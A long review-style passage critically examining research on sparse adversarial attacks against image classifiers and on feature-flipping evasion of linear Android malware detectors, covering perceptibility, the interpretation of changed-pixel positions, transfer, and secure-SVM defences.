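Later studies come closer to the inspector's position but test other kinds of attack. *SCOOTER* (2025) tests attacks with no norm limit and has people rate single pictures on a scale from "Definitely Modified" to "Definitely Real". *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019) notes that visible artefacts appear when an attack has to fool a robust network reliably, then compares two dense attacks with 35 participants. In *IAP* (2025), 28 people with a background in machine learning spotted an ordinary patch 94.5% of the time, but spotted a patch designed to blend in only 4.2% of the time.

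Most papers on attacks include no such test. Sen and colleagues surveyed 32 papers and found 27 that used pixel norms. A fifth of those assumed without evidence that the norm matched human perception, and half used it because other papers did. *SPARC* (Ho, Nguyen and Le, 2026) still calls its attack visually subtle because its average L2 size is small. But people noticed one dense change to the macaw image at about a quarter of the L2 size needed for them to notice another, so when attacks differ in shape, a small L2 size is weak evidence that a change is hard to notice.

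### Hiding changes in texture

Croce and Hein tried to make sparse attacks invisible by limiting each pixel's change according to its surroundings. A bright dot stands out against a clear sky but can disappear in grass. Their attack therefore allows larger changes where neighbouring pixels already differ and none where they are all alike.

For each channel value x, the attack takes the pixel and its two horizontal neighbours and computes the standard deviation of the three values. It does the same vertically. The local limit σ is the square root of the smaller result, and the new value must lie between

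(1 − κσ)x and (1 + κσ)x,

where κ sets how strict the limit is. Suppose a value of 0.5 has horizontal neighbours of 0.3 and 0.7 and vertical neighbours of 0.4 and 0.6. With κ = 0.4, the setting for CIFAR-10, it can move by about 0.06, roughly twice the customary dense limit.

Taking the smaller of the two deviations protects straight edges. Along the side of a building, brightness varies a lot from left to right but hardly at all from top to bottom, so σ is close to zero and the attack hardly changes the edge. The attack also scales a pixel's three channels together, which makes the pixel lighter or darker with little change in hue.

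The texture-limited attack is harder to see, but it changes many more pixels. In one ImageNet example, the unrestricted attack changed 0.04% of the picture, about 20 pixels, and the texture-limited one changed 2.7%, about 1,350. A third version, with one fixed limit for every pixel, also changed 2.7%, but Croce and Hein describe the result as clearly visible. Because these last two attacks changed the same number of pixels, the difference in visibility in that example comes from where the changes lie and how they fit their surroundings.

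The restricted attack fails more often, even when it can change more pixels. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network with 88.4% clean accuracy, changing ten pixels without restriction reduced accuracy to 2.2%, while changing 100 pixels under the texture limit reduced it only to 27.6%. The 27.6% result came from a version of projected gradient descent, whose changes were more visible than those of a slower search that left accuracy at 52.4%. Lowering κ made the projected gradient descent attack's changes harder to see, but the attack also succeeded less often.

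The restriction also changes which defences work. The next table gives the lowest accuracy under any of the attacks tried, on 500 CIFAR-10 images.

| Training | Clean accuracy | 10 pixels, any colour | 100 pixels, texture-limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 2.2% | 27.6% |
| L-infinity | 79.9% | 10.8% | 50.4% |
| L2 | 80.4% | 13.8% | 53.2% |
| Unrestricted sparse attacks | 82.3% | 46.0% | 34.6% |
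| Texture-limited sparse attacks | 76.2% | 5.6% | 62.8% |

Training against dense noise helps a good deal against texture-limited changes and much less against unrestricted ones. On MNIST the contrast is starker: a network trained against L-infinity noise kept 88.2% accuracy when the attacker could make texture-limited changes to 50 pixels, and 0.0% when the attacker could recolour 15 freely. A sparse attack that keeps its changes small thus exploits much the same weakness as a dense attack. The weakness that dense training leaves open is to large changes in single pixels, which are also the easiest to see. (Later attacks broke similar networks trained on unrestricted sparse changes, so the 46.0% is probably too high.)

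Croce and Hein call the texture-limited changes imperceivable based on example pictures. They ran no test with viewers, and their rule is a plausible guess about vision. The cat photograph suggests that the rule leaves out where people look. People noticed changes around the eyes much sooner than scattered ones, presumably because they look at eyes first, and the rule would allow changes there because the area around an eye has plenty of texture.

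### L1 attacks without large changes

The texture rule makes the changes smaller, but the attacks succeed somewhat less often. Shirian and colleagues found that L1 attacks on ordinary networks kept a median 97% of their success when the caps described earlier ruled out large changes.

The 97% median is partly a product of the method. For each of the 18 combinations of attack, network and dataset, the researchers tried caps from 64/255 down to 2/255 and reported the tightest one that kept at least 95% of the uncapped success, so the median could not have been below 95%. The size of the caps is more informative. In 11 of the 18 combinations, the cap was 8/255 or less, so the attack also stayed within the customary limit for dense attacks.

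Shirian and colleagues tested whether capped attacks look less concentrated only because they make a smaller total change. They reran the uncapped attack on each image with exactly the same total change (L1 size) as the capped attack. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, the uncapped version of one attack had a median peak of 117/255 and an effective support of 215 values, while the capped version had a peak of 4/255 and an effective support of 1,770.

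Another control shows why the large changes had seemed necessary. When the researchers clipped one attack's largest changes after it had finished, its success rate on CIFAR-10 fell to 3.8%. When they capped the changes from the start, the same attack succeeded on 91.9% of images. So the solution that the uncapped attack finds depends on its large changes, but another solution without them usually exists. For L1 attacks on standard networks, the large changes come mostly from the way the algorithms search.

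The uncapped attacks were also weaker than they could have been. On a vision transformer, one attack succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and 78.8% with a cap of 32/255, even though the uncapped version could have made any change the capped version made. The uncapped version must have missed many adversarial examples, which makes the capped version look better by comparison. This doesn't overturn the main result, because stronger versions of two attacks on CIFAR-10 still kept about 96% of their success under the cap.

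Adversarially trained networks gave mixed results. For a network trained against L1 attacks, caps of 32/255 and 64/255 were enough for the two attacks tested. For two transformers trained against L-infinity noise, one attack lost more than 5% of its success under every cap. This would be expected if training against dense noise had removed the spread-out solutions and left the concentrated ones. The other attack kept all its success on the ImageNet transformer with a cap of 4/255, but it succeeded on only 6% of images even without the cap, so this is weak evidence about what a strong attack would need.

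None of this applies directly to L0 attacks, because an attacker who may change only five values can't replace large changes with many small ones. Shirian and colleagues did not test such an attacker. A network can be vulnerable both to a thousand changes of 4/255 and to five changes across the full range.

By two learned image distances, LPIPS and DISTS, the capped attack on the ResNet-50 was 68% and 62% closer to the original, but Shirian and colleagues say that this doesn't establish that the changes are invisible to people. In Sen and colleagues' experiment with the macaw, which measured distance by a network's internal features, people noticed scattered red pixels at a distance of 1.8 but a dense attack only at 13.6. LPIPS and DISTS may predict what people notice better than that measure does, but they can't replace tests with viewers. The results for the panda are more encouraging.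 People noticed a dense attack only when the changes reached about 4/255 over the whole picture, and the capped attack makes changes of that size to only about 1% of the values.

### Whether a visible change counts

Researchers disagree about whether a change that people can see should count as adversarial if it does not affect their own answer.

Sharif and colleagues argue for excluding it on security grounds. They say adversarial examples are dangerous because people don't recognise them. An airport guard who notices a disguise can stop the wearer, whatever the face-recognition system outputs. Sen and colleagues describe the same assumption in terms of an inspector who removes suspicious inputs before they reach the classifier. With such an inspector, fifty brightly coloured dots on a photograph are a poor attack. Requiring changes to be invisible also keeps the original label correct,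 because two pictures that look identical must show the same thing.

The opposing argument starts from systems that no person monitors. Croce and Hein compare L0 attacks to failed pixels, a sticker on a refrigerator or dirt on a windscreen. All of these are visible, and a classifier should cope with them. A tiny coordinated change to every pixel seems to them much less likely in practice. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) cites attacks with stickers and fake eyeglasses and argues that resistance to any single, simply defined kind of change is probably not enough. Modern Descartes' personal essay *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review* compares proofs about norm limits to looking for lost keys only under the streetlight.

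Goodfellow instead justifies the limit as a way to know the correct answer for an altered picture, since a norm lets researchers carry over the original's label without asking anyone. On this account, a limit should be judged by whether the label stays correct within it, not by whether the changes are invisible. He prefers L-infinity because, under L0, L1 and L2, a digit can be closer to a digit of another class than to a noisy copy of itself, though he grants that L0 and L1 do better in other examples. Heshmati and colleagues also ask that the main class stay perceptible, but concede that attacks which control only the number of changes are often visible.

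The choice between these criteria depends on what the attack is meant to show. A claim that someone could slip an input past a human check needs evidence that people miss the change, and there is hardly any such evidence for scattered-pixel attacks. A claim about how a classifier fails needs only a changed input whose label everyone agrees on. Changing five channel values in a photograph of a dog meets that standard even if all five changes are visible. Changing thirty-five pixels in a handwritten digit may not, and the only way to find out is to ask people what they see. Invisibility also can't be a general rule, because readers can always see a changed word. Attacks on text should be judged by whether the sentence keeps its meaning.

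## Where the changed pixels lie and what that says about the classifier

A dense attack changes nearly every value in a picture, so the positions of its changes carry no information. A sparse attack changes only a few chosen pixels, and researchers often treat their positions as evidence about the classifier. *SAIF* (2022), which presents an attack of the same name, claims that limiting the number of changes helps to "identify the most vulnerable pixels in natural images". Others go further and take the positions as a sign of what the classifier relies on to recognise an object. Either reading holds only if the positions depend more on the classifier than on the attack.

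### Changes around heads and antlers

Modas and colleagues found that the pixels SparseFool changed in ImageNet photographs of animals clustered around important areas such as the head. The changed pixels showed no consistent preference for eyes, ears or noses, and in many pictures they also spread elsewhere. For a Chihuahua and an ostrich, the changes computed for three networks all lay around the important areas, though some were more concentrated than others. On CIFAR-10, the changes to animal pictures often fell on the face. SparseFool computes a separate set of changes for each picture, so the changes differ even when they fall on the same kind of feature.

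The researchers also noticed a link between where the changed pixels lay and the wrong label. When the classifier mistook a bird for a plane, the changed pixels seemed to trace parts of a plane, such as its wings, tail or turbine. When the wrong label was "deer", the changed pixels lay mostly around the head and looked like antlers.

Modas and colleagues made these observations by eye. They did not measure what share of the changed pixels fell on the head, or compare it with the head's share of the picture. If an animal fills half the photograph, about half of any randomly chosen pixels will fall on it. In his doctoral thesis, *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, Modas (2022) calls the finding a "qualitative correlation", though he thinks it suggests a deep connection between adversarial examples and the features that classifiers learn.

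### Overlap with activation maps

A class activation map is a heat map of the regions in a picture that support a given class. Grad-CAM, a common version, takes the outputs of a late convolutional layer, weights each one by how strongly the class's score responds to it, and adds them up. For VGG-16, the result is usually a grid of 14 × 14 cells, each covering 16 × 16 pixels. It can show that support comes from a dog's head, but it is too coarse to single out one pixel.

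*Structured Adversarial Attack* (2018) used such maps to interpret StrAttack, which changes pixels in groups. It sets the changes made by StrAttack and by an older attack, C&W, beside activation maps for the original and altered pictures, under both the original and the target class. Heshmati and colleagues credit the same paper with an interpretability score, which they also use. The score starts from a saliency map, which rates each pixel by how much a change there would affect the classification, and keeps only the pixels above a threshold. If B is 1 for those pixels and 0 elsewhere, and Δ is the attacker's change, the score is

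‖B × Δ‖₂ / ‖Δ‖₂,

where B and Δ are multiplied value by value. It divides the L2 size of the part of the change that lies on sensitive pixels by the L2 size of the whole change.

A score should be compared with what random changes would produce. Suppose the sensitive pixels cover a quarter of the picture, and an attacker changes 100 values by equal amounts at random positions. About 25 of the changes will land on sensitive pixels, which gives a score of √0.25, or 0.5. If half of them land there, the score is 0.71. Because the score measures agreement with a map of the classifier's sensitivity, even a perfect 1 shows only that the attack found sensitive pixels, which may contribute nothing to recognising the original object.

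### Obscuring noise and leading noise

The most detailed interpretation of individual changes comes from Lin, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Adversarial Examples via Sparse Adversarial Attack*. They argue that earlier sparse attacks changed too many pixels for anyone to interpret. Their own attack starts with a dense change of up to 4/255 per value, learns a weight for every value while penalising the number of weights above zero, and discards the changes with low weights. On ImageNet, Lin and colleagues fooled a VGG-16 on every picture with an average of 57 changes. (They call these pixels, but their percentages match channel values.)

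The researchers distinguish two kinds of change in their results. "Obscuring noise" covers features of the true class, which stops the classifier from recognising it, while "leading noise" adds features of the wrong class. In their main example, VGG-16 labels a picture of a candle as toilet tissue after the attack. The Grad-CAM map for "candle" highlights the wick on the clean picture, and some of the changes lie over that wick. Others lie within a shape that the researchers identify as toilet tissue, which the map for "toilet tissue" highlights on the altered picture. In a second example, the attack makes a ResNet-50 label a canoe as a wing.

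Lin and colleagues say they are the first to explain how such changes mislead a network, but Modas and colleagues had described much the same two patterns seven years earlier, in changes around heads and changes shaped like antlers. What Lin and colleagues add is a comparison with activation maps, but it lacks an important control. In the candle example, one map shows "candle" on the clean picture and the other shows "toilet tissue" on the altered one, so both the picture and the class differ. Without a map for "toilet tissue" on the clean picture, nobody can tell whether the attack created that pattern. The candle's white body may have somewhat activated the "toilet tissue" class even before the attack. *Structured Adversarial Attack* has a better design because it shows maps for both classes.

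The two kinds of noise may not be separate either. An attack succeeds by raising the wrong class's score relative to the right class's, and a single changed pixel can do this in both ways, for example by lowering the score for "candle" by 0.3 and raising the score for "toilet tissue" by 0.2. One could test this by restoring the pixels over the wick and leaving the rest of the attack in place. If those pixels only obscure the wick, the score for "candle" should recover while the score for "toilet tissue" hardly moves. If the other changed pixels only add evidence for "toilet tissue", restoring them instead should lower that score and hardly move the score for "candle".

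"Obscuring" is also hard to take literally when there are very few changes. In one example, Lin and colleagues used VGG-16 to choose four values to change in a photograph of a panda. A different network, VGG-19, then labelled the photograph "mink" with 97.9% confidence. Four changed values can't hide a panda, though a few dozen changed pixels might hide something as small as a wick.

### Pixels that are enough for the right answer

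The opposite experiment keeps a few pixels and removes the rest. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) reports that networks trained on CIFAR-10 make confident predictions even with 95% of the picture masked, which leaves about 51 of its 1,024 pixels. People can't make out any meaningful feature in what remains. On ImageNet, pixels near the border are enough to train and test a network.

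The paper calls this overinterpretation and stresses that it involves no altered pixels. The patterns are real regularities in the dataset, and a network that uses them gets high accuracy on the test set. The network's mistake is to treat them as sufficient evidence when no recognisable part of the object is visible.

A set of pixels is sufficient if the classifier still gives the right answer when it sees only those pixels. A set is vulnerable if some change to those pixels alone makes the classifier give a wrong answer. The two properties can belong to entirely different pixels, as a linear classifier with four inputs shows. Suppose its score is

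x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 5x₄,

and it answers "cat" when the score is above zero. The picture has the values 1, 1, 1 and 0, so its score is 3. Masking sets a value to 0.

- The first pixel is sufficient. With everything else masked, the score is 1 and the answer is still "cat". But it is not vulnerable, since even if an attacker turns it black, the other two keep the score at 2.
- The fourth pixel is vulnerable. Turning it white lowers the score to −2. But it is not sufficient, because it is black in the original and contributes nothing to the answer "cat".

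An attack on this classifier would always choose the fourth pixel. Anyone judging by the pixel's position would wrongly conclude that the classifier had used it to recognise the cat. Photographs offer many places for such an attack, since an attacker can put a misleading colour on a plain background.

Overinterpretation also casts doubt on the idea of an "important area". When researchers say that changed pixels lie on or off the object, they use a person's idea of what matters in the picture. If a network can classify photographs from their borders, changes near the border may lie on evidence that it uses. Modas describes a related problem in which classifiers can mistake a fish on grass for a rabbit because they rely partly on the background.

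### Whether another attack would choose the same pixels

If we can learn something about the classifier from where the changed pixels lie, different attacks on the same picture should change pixels in similar positions. The most direct check is to count the pixels that two attacks both change. Without that count, the number of pixels each attack changes still limits how similar their positions can be. Lin and colleagues show three ImageNet pictures on which their attack and an older one reached the same target class.

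| Picture | Target class | Older attack | Changes, older attack | Changes, Lin and colleagues | Largest possible shared part of the older attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | wombat | C&W L0 | 3,555 | 123 | 3.5% |
| Airship | garter snake | GreedyFool | 1,070 | 107 | 10.0% |
| Guitar | tailed frog | Homotopy | 1,731 | 218 | 12.6% |

At least 87% of the older attack's positions are absent from the newer solution, even if the newer attack used only positions that the older one had also chosen. The newer attack reached the target class without them, so anyone interpreting the 3,555 changes to the castle would mostly have been interpreting changes that the attack did not need.

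The same problem affects the attack by Lin and colleagues. Their method needed 57 changes on average, while Cinà and colleagues needed a median of only five on another ImageNet network. The networks differ, so the counts aren't directly comparable, but fewer changes may well be enough for many of the pictures that Lin and colleagues interpret.

Duhme and colleagues compared ℓ1-APGD, an attack that limits the L1 norm of the change, with AFW, which can't use that norm. They ran AFW with a very close one instead (p = 1.01 rather than 1). In examples from a ResNet-18 trained on flower photographs, ℓ1-APGD's changes were more concentrated on the flower than AFW's. Both attacks targeted the same network under nearly the same limit, so the difference must come mostly from the algorithms.

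Duhme and colleagues report that this difference largely disappeared after adversarial training, but this doesn't show that robust networks no longer have their weak points on the object. They compared the attacks by eye and didn't measure how much of the change lay on the flower. For some adversarially trained transformers, both attacks altered nearly the whole picture, so the changes must have covered both the object and the background.

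Heshmati and colleagues expect the positions of changed pixels to be more informative after adversarial training. They argue that ordinary networks use noise-like features, whereas robust ones use features that people recognise, so an attack on a robust network has to replace a meaningful region of the image with something that looks like part of the target class. This is plausible, but it applies only to changes large enough to look like part of another object, so it gives no reason to interpret the positions of five scattered pixels on an ordinary network.

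### Positions built into the attack

Most attacks choose pixels by a rule, and that rule can produce a pattern in where the changed pixels lie. Fan, Wu and colleagues observe in *Sparse Adversarial Attack via Perturbation Factorization* that many earlier methods fixed the positions by hand or by a rule of thumb and then optimised only the size of the changes. Their attack optimises both by writing each change as the product of two variables, one for its size and one for whether to change that pixel.

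SparseFool and JSMA choose pixels by sensitivity. SparseFool changes the values with the steepest slopes first, so its changes fall on sensitive areas by design. JSMA chooses pixels using a saliency map, and the interpretability score described above takes its map from the JSMA paper. JSMA would therefore score well even if the map had nothing to do with how the network recognises objects.

The attack by Lin and colleagues is instead biased towards mid-tones, because of the way it keeps values between 0 and 1. In the final step, it enlarges the remaining changes, but it never moves a value x by more than the smaller of x and 1 − x. A mid-grey value of 0.5 can go all the way to black or white, but a value of 0.1 can only move to somewhere between 0 and 0.2, and a value that is already black or white can't move at all. The attack therefore can't change a black background, however sensitive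 the network is there, although an attacker who could use any colour might find it the best place to put a white dot.

Group attacks penalise scattered changes, so they tend to change pixels in blocks. The coherent regions that Heshmati and colleagues obtain therefore come partly from the penalty, though the network still influences where the blocks go.

The one-pixel attack and the random search of Croce and colleagues use only the network's outputs and have no such preference for steep slopes. If their changes also clustered on heads more than chance would predict, that would be better evidence than the clustering of SparseFool's changes. But the search should be limited to close to the smallest number of pixels that works. With 150 pixels on a VGG-16, so many positions work that we can learn little from the ones it finds.

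### Random positions and other networks

Modas and colleagues ran a control that gave extreme colours to randomly chosen values. It fooled networks far less often than SparseFool did, but it differed from SparseFool in both positions and colours. To isolate the effect of position, they would also have needed to test optimised colours at random positions, and random colours at the positions SparseFool chose.

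Attacks confined to a fixed region, such as a border or a corner patch, often succeed even though the attacker doesn't choose the location. This suggests that, with enough pixels, well-chosen colours can work almost anywhere in the image, even far from the object.

If several networks depend on the same part of an animal, changes there should harm all of them. Modas and colleagues used 4,000 ImageNet pictures to test whether changes made for one network also work on another. They concluded that networks share some information that SparseFool exploits, but that the changes are mostly specific to one network. The next table compares their results with the random control for the same network. That control used about as many changes as SparseFool needs on the tested network, so the last column scales the control's result to the number of changes SparseFool made for the original network, assuming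 that success grows in proportion to the number of changes.

| Changes made for | Tested on | Pictures fooled | Random control | Random control, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | ResNet-101 | 10.8% | 13.2% | 10.3% |
| VGG-16 | DenseNet-161 | 8.2% | 14.5% | 9.0% |
| ResNet-101 | VGG-16 | 25.3% | 18.2% | 23.3% |
| ResNet-101 | DenseNet-161 | 12.1% | 14.5% | 11.5% |
| DenseNet-161 | VGG-16 | 28.2% | 18.2% | 29.3% |
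| DenseNet-161 | ResNet-101 | 17.5% | 13.2% | 16.6% |

In all six cases, SparseFool's changes harmed another network about as much as the same number of random changes would be expected to, with a difference of at most about two percentage points. Modas and colleagues note that changes transfer better from larger networks to smaller ones, and the table suggests this is because SparseFool changes more pixels on the larger networks.

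The adjustment is rough because it relies on median counts and an assumed proportion, but its result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the head is a shared weak point. SparseFool's changes seemed to lie around the important areas for every network, yet on a network they weren't made for, they worked no better than randomly scattered changes. Their success seems to depend on positions and colours that precisely match one network's weights.

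Ming, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Transferable Structural Sparse Adversarial Attack Via Exact Group Sparsity Training*, blame poor transfer partly on attacks that limit the size and number of changes regardless of their location. The attack by Lin and colleagues does transfer well. Changes made for VGG-19 fooled VGG-16 on 99.1% of pictures, ResNet-101 on 63.3% and ResNet-152 on 55.1%. The positions it changes could matter to several networks, or the transfer could come from the dense attack it starts with, since dense changes often transfer.

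In the same test, changes that an older attack, FMN, made for ResNet-101 fooled that network on 60.1% of pictures but VGG-16 on 82.6%. If the attack worked mainly because it placed changes carefully for one network, it should have fooled ResNet-101 more often than VGG-16. VGG-16 may be easy to fool with that many changes, and a control with the same number of random changes would show whether it is.

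### Testing every position

Another test of how much position matters is to give the successful pixel's new colour to the pixel beside it instead. In a convolutional network with 3 × 3 filters, a pixel usually affects nine positions in each map of the first layer, and its neighbour affects six of the same nine. But the colour reaches those six through different weights, and a filter that detects edges may have weights of opposite sign next to each other. The effect could therefore persist, vanish or reverse.

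If a one-pixel attack usually still worked after the change was moved to a neighbouring pixel, the vulnerable area would be a small region, and there would be no point in asking why the attack changed one pixel rather than its neighbour. If the attack usually failed after the move, the pixel's position would mainly reflect how the image lines up with the network's filters. There is evidence of such sensitivity in transformers, where patches aligned with the network's tiles lose much of their success when shifted by one pixel, but a patch that fills a tile is very different from a single pixel.

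On small pictures, researchers could test every pixel instead of relying on the ones an attack chooses. A CIFAR-10 picture has 1,024 pixels, and there are eight colours in which every channel is either 0 or 1, so testing every such one-pixel change would take 8,192 classifications. Some random searches use more than that, 10,000 queries on one picture. Researchers could then map every pixel at which one of these extreme colours changes the label, count them, and check whether they lie next to each other and whether they fall on the object more often than its size would predict. They could also compare the maps of two networks to see whether the networks share weak points.

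Without such a map, an attack shows only that changing these pixels to these colours is enough to change this network's answer on this picture. Anyone can confirm that by running the network once on the changed picture, however the attack chose the pixels. Calling them the most vulnerable pixels requires comparing them with the other sets that would also work, and the attacks compared here show that such sets can differ greatly in size. To say that the classifier relies on them to recognise the object, researchers would have to mask them in the original picture and check whether the classifier still gives the right answer.

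## Android malware detectors and a handful of flipped features

With photographs, researchers have to guess from the changed pixels what a network relies on. Some malware detectors, however, are linear, so anyone with a copy can read the weight of every input. A detector for Android phones describes an app by a long list of yes-or-no features, stored as 1 or 0, such as whether the app asks for permission to send text messages, or whether its code calls a certain system function or contains a certain network address.

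An attacker can only flip such a feature or leave it alone. After k flips, the L0 and L1 sizes are both k, the L2 size is √k, and the L-infinity size is 1 however large k is. A limit on L-infinity is therefore useless here, because any limit below 1 forbids every change and a limit of 1 lets the attacker change every feature. A dense change of 8/255 is impossible because an app can't have about 3% of a permission. Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, reject the L-infinity norm for this reason and limit the number of changed features instead.

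### Twenty additions to a list of half a million

Grosse and colleagues used DREBIN, a collection of 129,013 Android apps, 5,560 of them malicious. Its makers gave the same name to a linear detector, which the later studies attack. The dataset has 545,333 features in total. About 97% of these are network addresses or the names of app components, and most of the addresses occur in only one app. An app therefore has only 48 of the features on average, or 62 if it is malicious.

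An attack must leave the malware working, so the researchers let the attacker add features but not remove them. The added features also had to be entries in the manifest, the file in which every Android app declares its components and the permissions it requests, which left 233,727 to choose from. The attacker could add at most 20, which would take an average malicious app from 62 features to 82, just within the range for the middle half of malicious apps (35 to 83). Twenty features are only 0.004% of the full feature list but about a third of the average malicious app's original count, so the share of the input changed, though useful for images, is a poor measure of the size of a change here.

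The attack is a version of JSMA, the early sparse attack on handwritten digits. At each step, it adds the feature whose gradient most favours the label "harmless". Grosse and colleagues ran it against 35 neural networks with one to four hidden layers. Between 35% and 84% of the malware that a network had detected got past it after the attack, and for 32 of the networks more than half did. On average, the attack added between 10.5 and 17.8 features, depending on the network.

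The researchers also tried three defences. Distillation, which trains a second network on the output probabilities of the first, reduced evasion only a little. Retraining on attacked apps made most networks more resistant, but the benefit depended on the settings. Using fewer features generally made evasion easier, even though it should have left the attacker with fewer options. When the researchers trained networks on manifest features alone, evasion rose from about 62% to as much as 99%, probably because these networks no longer used features of the code, which this attacker could not change.

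Croce and colleagues tested their random search on DREBIN under the same two restrictions, with an attacker who sees only the detector's output scores. The detector, a network with one hidden layer of 200 units, missed 4.3% of malware and wrongly flagged 1.0% of harmless apps. Its overall accuracy was 98.85%, but a detector that called every app harmless would reach about 96%. Croce and colleagues describe the attack's success rate as very high with 80 or 160 added features and up to 10,000 queries. When queries were few, the search did better than attacks based on estimated gradients.

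This experiment shows that sparse attacks on malware detectors don't need access to the network's weights, but it doesn't show how few changes would work. The random search always makes as many changes as it is allowed, so an average malicious app would end up with 142 or 222 features, far more than most malware has.

### Three large weights or twenty-one small ones

The reason so few changes are enough is easier to see in a linear detector than in a neural network. Suppose a detector adds up the weights of the features an app has, plus a constant, and flags the app if the total is zero or more. A malicious app scores 2.0. The attacker can remove a feature with a positive weight or add one with a negative weight, and either change lowers the score by the size of that weight.

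Suppose an app scores 2.0 and the detector flags any score of zero or above as malware. If the three most useful features have weights of size 1.0, 0.7 and 0.5, flipping them in turn lowers the score to 1.0, 0.3 and then −0.2, so the detector passes the app as harmless. If no weight is larger than 0.1, twenty flips can lower the score only to zero, so the attacker needs at least 21.

Dividing every weight and the constant by ten would shrink the weights without changing any decision, and three flips would still be enough to fool the detector. A cap therefore makes the detector harder to fool only if malware still scores high, which now takes many small pieces of evidence. If the constant is zero, a score of 2.0 requires at least 20 suspicious features. Malware with only a few can't score that high, so a capped detector may miss some malware even when nobody is attacking.

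### The secure SVM

Demontis, Melis and colleagues turned this arithmetic into a training method in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017). They started from Drebin, a detector that uses a support vector machine (SVM), which is a linear classifier trained to leave as wide a gap as possible between the two classes. Their secure SVM keeps the same training objective and adds an upper and a lower limit on every weight.

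Demontis and colleagues trained the ordinary and secure SVMs on 30,000 apps, kept the 10,000 most informative features, and set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless apps. The attacker had complete knowledge of the detector. The ordinary SVM's detection rate dropped to 60% after two changes per app, while the secure SVM's rate dropped to the same level only after 15. They describe this as an improvement of about ten times, though these figures give a factor of 7.5.

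The weights explain most of the difference. The largest weight averaged 2.5 in the ordinary SVM and 0.5 in the secure one. Among the features that the attack changed most often, the heaviest had 0.25% of the total weight in the ordinary SVM, which is 25 times an equal share among 10,000 features. In the secure SVM, the heaviest had 0.04%, four times an equal share. The evenness measure E, the average weight divided by the largest, was therefore at most about 0.04 for the ordinary SVM and 0.25 for the secure one.

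Training also gave the secure SVM smaller weights on features typical of harmless apps than on features typical of malware. The attack on it therefore mostly removed features, while the attack on the ordinary SVM mostly added them. This helps the defender even when the number of changes is the same, because removing a feature from a working app is usually harder than adding one the app never uses.

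Untargeted changes to the code did much less harm. Demontis and colleagues ran malware through seven increasingly severe variants of a commercial tool that disguises code to protect it from copying. At a 1% false-alarm rate, every detector trained on the full set of features still caught at least 90% of the malware. The tool altered many features without regard to their weights and did less damage than two well-chosen changes. As with random pixels in photographs, the choice of changes matters more than their number.

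No choice of weights helps once the attacker can make enough changes. Demontis and colleagues also simulated an attacker who makes malware resemble harmless apps feature by feature. After many changes, the two kinds of app had nearly the same feature lists, so no classifier using only those lists could tell them apart. The paper attributes this weakness to the features themselves and recommends designing features that are harder to manipulate.

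### Opposite weights for opposite attacks

Evenly spread weights are the wrong choice against many small changes, as the classifier based on average brightness showed. Demontis and colleagues link their method to an earlier proof by Xu, Caramanis and Mannor that penalising the weights of an SVM is equivalent to training it against worst-case noise. The kind of penalty determines the kind of noise. Demontis and colleagues discuss the cases in the first two rows of the table below, and the third follows from the earlier formula for a dense attack on a linear score.

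| Limit on the attacker's change | What training should keep small | Weights that result |
|---|---|---|
| L1, which favours a few large changes | the largest absolute weight | similar in size |
| L2 | the L2 size of the weights | in between |
| L-infinity, which allows many small changes | the sum of the absolute weights | mostly zero |

In a variant of the earlier example, the first detector has only its three weights of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.5, and the second has a hundred weights of 0.1. If the features could take values between 0 and 1, an attacker might move each of them by 0.25. The first detector's score would drop by 0.55, from 2.0 to 1.45, and it would still flag the app. The second detector's score would drop by 2.5, and the app would get past it. The second detector was safer against flips because evading it took 21 changes, compared with three for the first.

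Designers of image classifiers have to choose between protecting against large changes to a few pixels and small changes spread over the whole image, because attackers can make either kind. Designers of malware detectors with yes-or-no features don't face this conflict, because those features can't be changed by small amounts. They can give up protection against small, spread-out changes without making the detector less secure. But they also give up having mostly zero weights, which would make the detector smaller and easier to interpret. Demontis and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between security and sparsity.

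### What the protection costs

Demontis and colleagues report that, without an attack, the secure SVM detected only slightly less malware than the ordinary one. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) found a much larger loss on newer apps. Both detectors were trained on apps from 2017 and 2018. Out of 5,952 malicious test apps, the ordinary SVM detected 5,330 (90%) and the secure SVM detected 4,108 (69%).

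The two results conflict less than they seem to. Pierazzi and colleagues chose the cap on the weights so that the secure SVM lost at most 2% of its AUC. AUC averages performance over all thresholds, so a small loss of AUC can accompany a large loss at one threshold. The 2017 comparison also held the rate of false alarms equal, but the detection counts do not, so the secure SVM may have flagged fewer harmless apps in return. Even so, a user who installs the secure SVM with the threshold set in training could miss one malicious app in five that the ordinary detector would have caught.

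Demontis and colleagues also tried a secure SVM that used only manifest features, reasoning that an attacker can't remove these without damaging the app. It detected significantly less malware even before any attack. Grosse and colleagues found that attacks evaded networks trained on the manifest alone more often. Together, these results suggest that a detector should spread its reliance over as many kinds of evidence as possible.

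### Features that belong to no working program

All the counts so far come from changing the list of features. A criminal has to change the app. Pierazzi and colleagues argue that an attack on the list may correspond to no program that anyone could build, and they set out four conditions for a real one:

- The attacker must have a way to make the change automatically.
- The altered program must still do what the original did.
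- It must look like an ordinary app to someone who inspects it.
- The change must survive routine clean-up, such as the removal of code or permissions that the app never uses.

The additions in the 2016 study are weak by the last condition, because a simple check for unused permissions could remove some of them before the app reached the detector.

An app's features depend on one another, whereas an attacker can set each pixel in an image independently to any value in the allowed range and still have a valid image. To add a call to a system function, an attacker may also have to add the code that prepares its inputs and everything that code refers to, and each addition may switch on further features. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features. They can push the classifier's score in either direction, and the attacker generally can't calculate them in advance.

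The paper proves that if no permitted change to the list fools the detector, no permitted change to the program will either, so robustness measured on the list carries over to real apps. It also proves that a successful attack on the list guarantees one on the program if the attacker can produce a valid program for every permitted change to the list. Pixels come close to meeting that condition, but apps generally don't, so an attack that succeeds on the list may fail on a real app.

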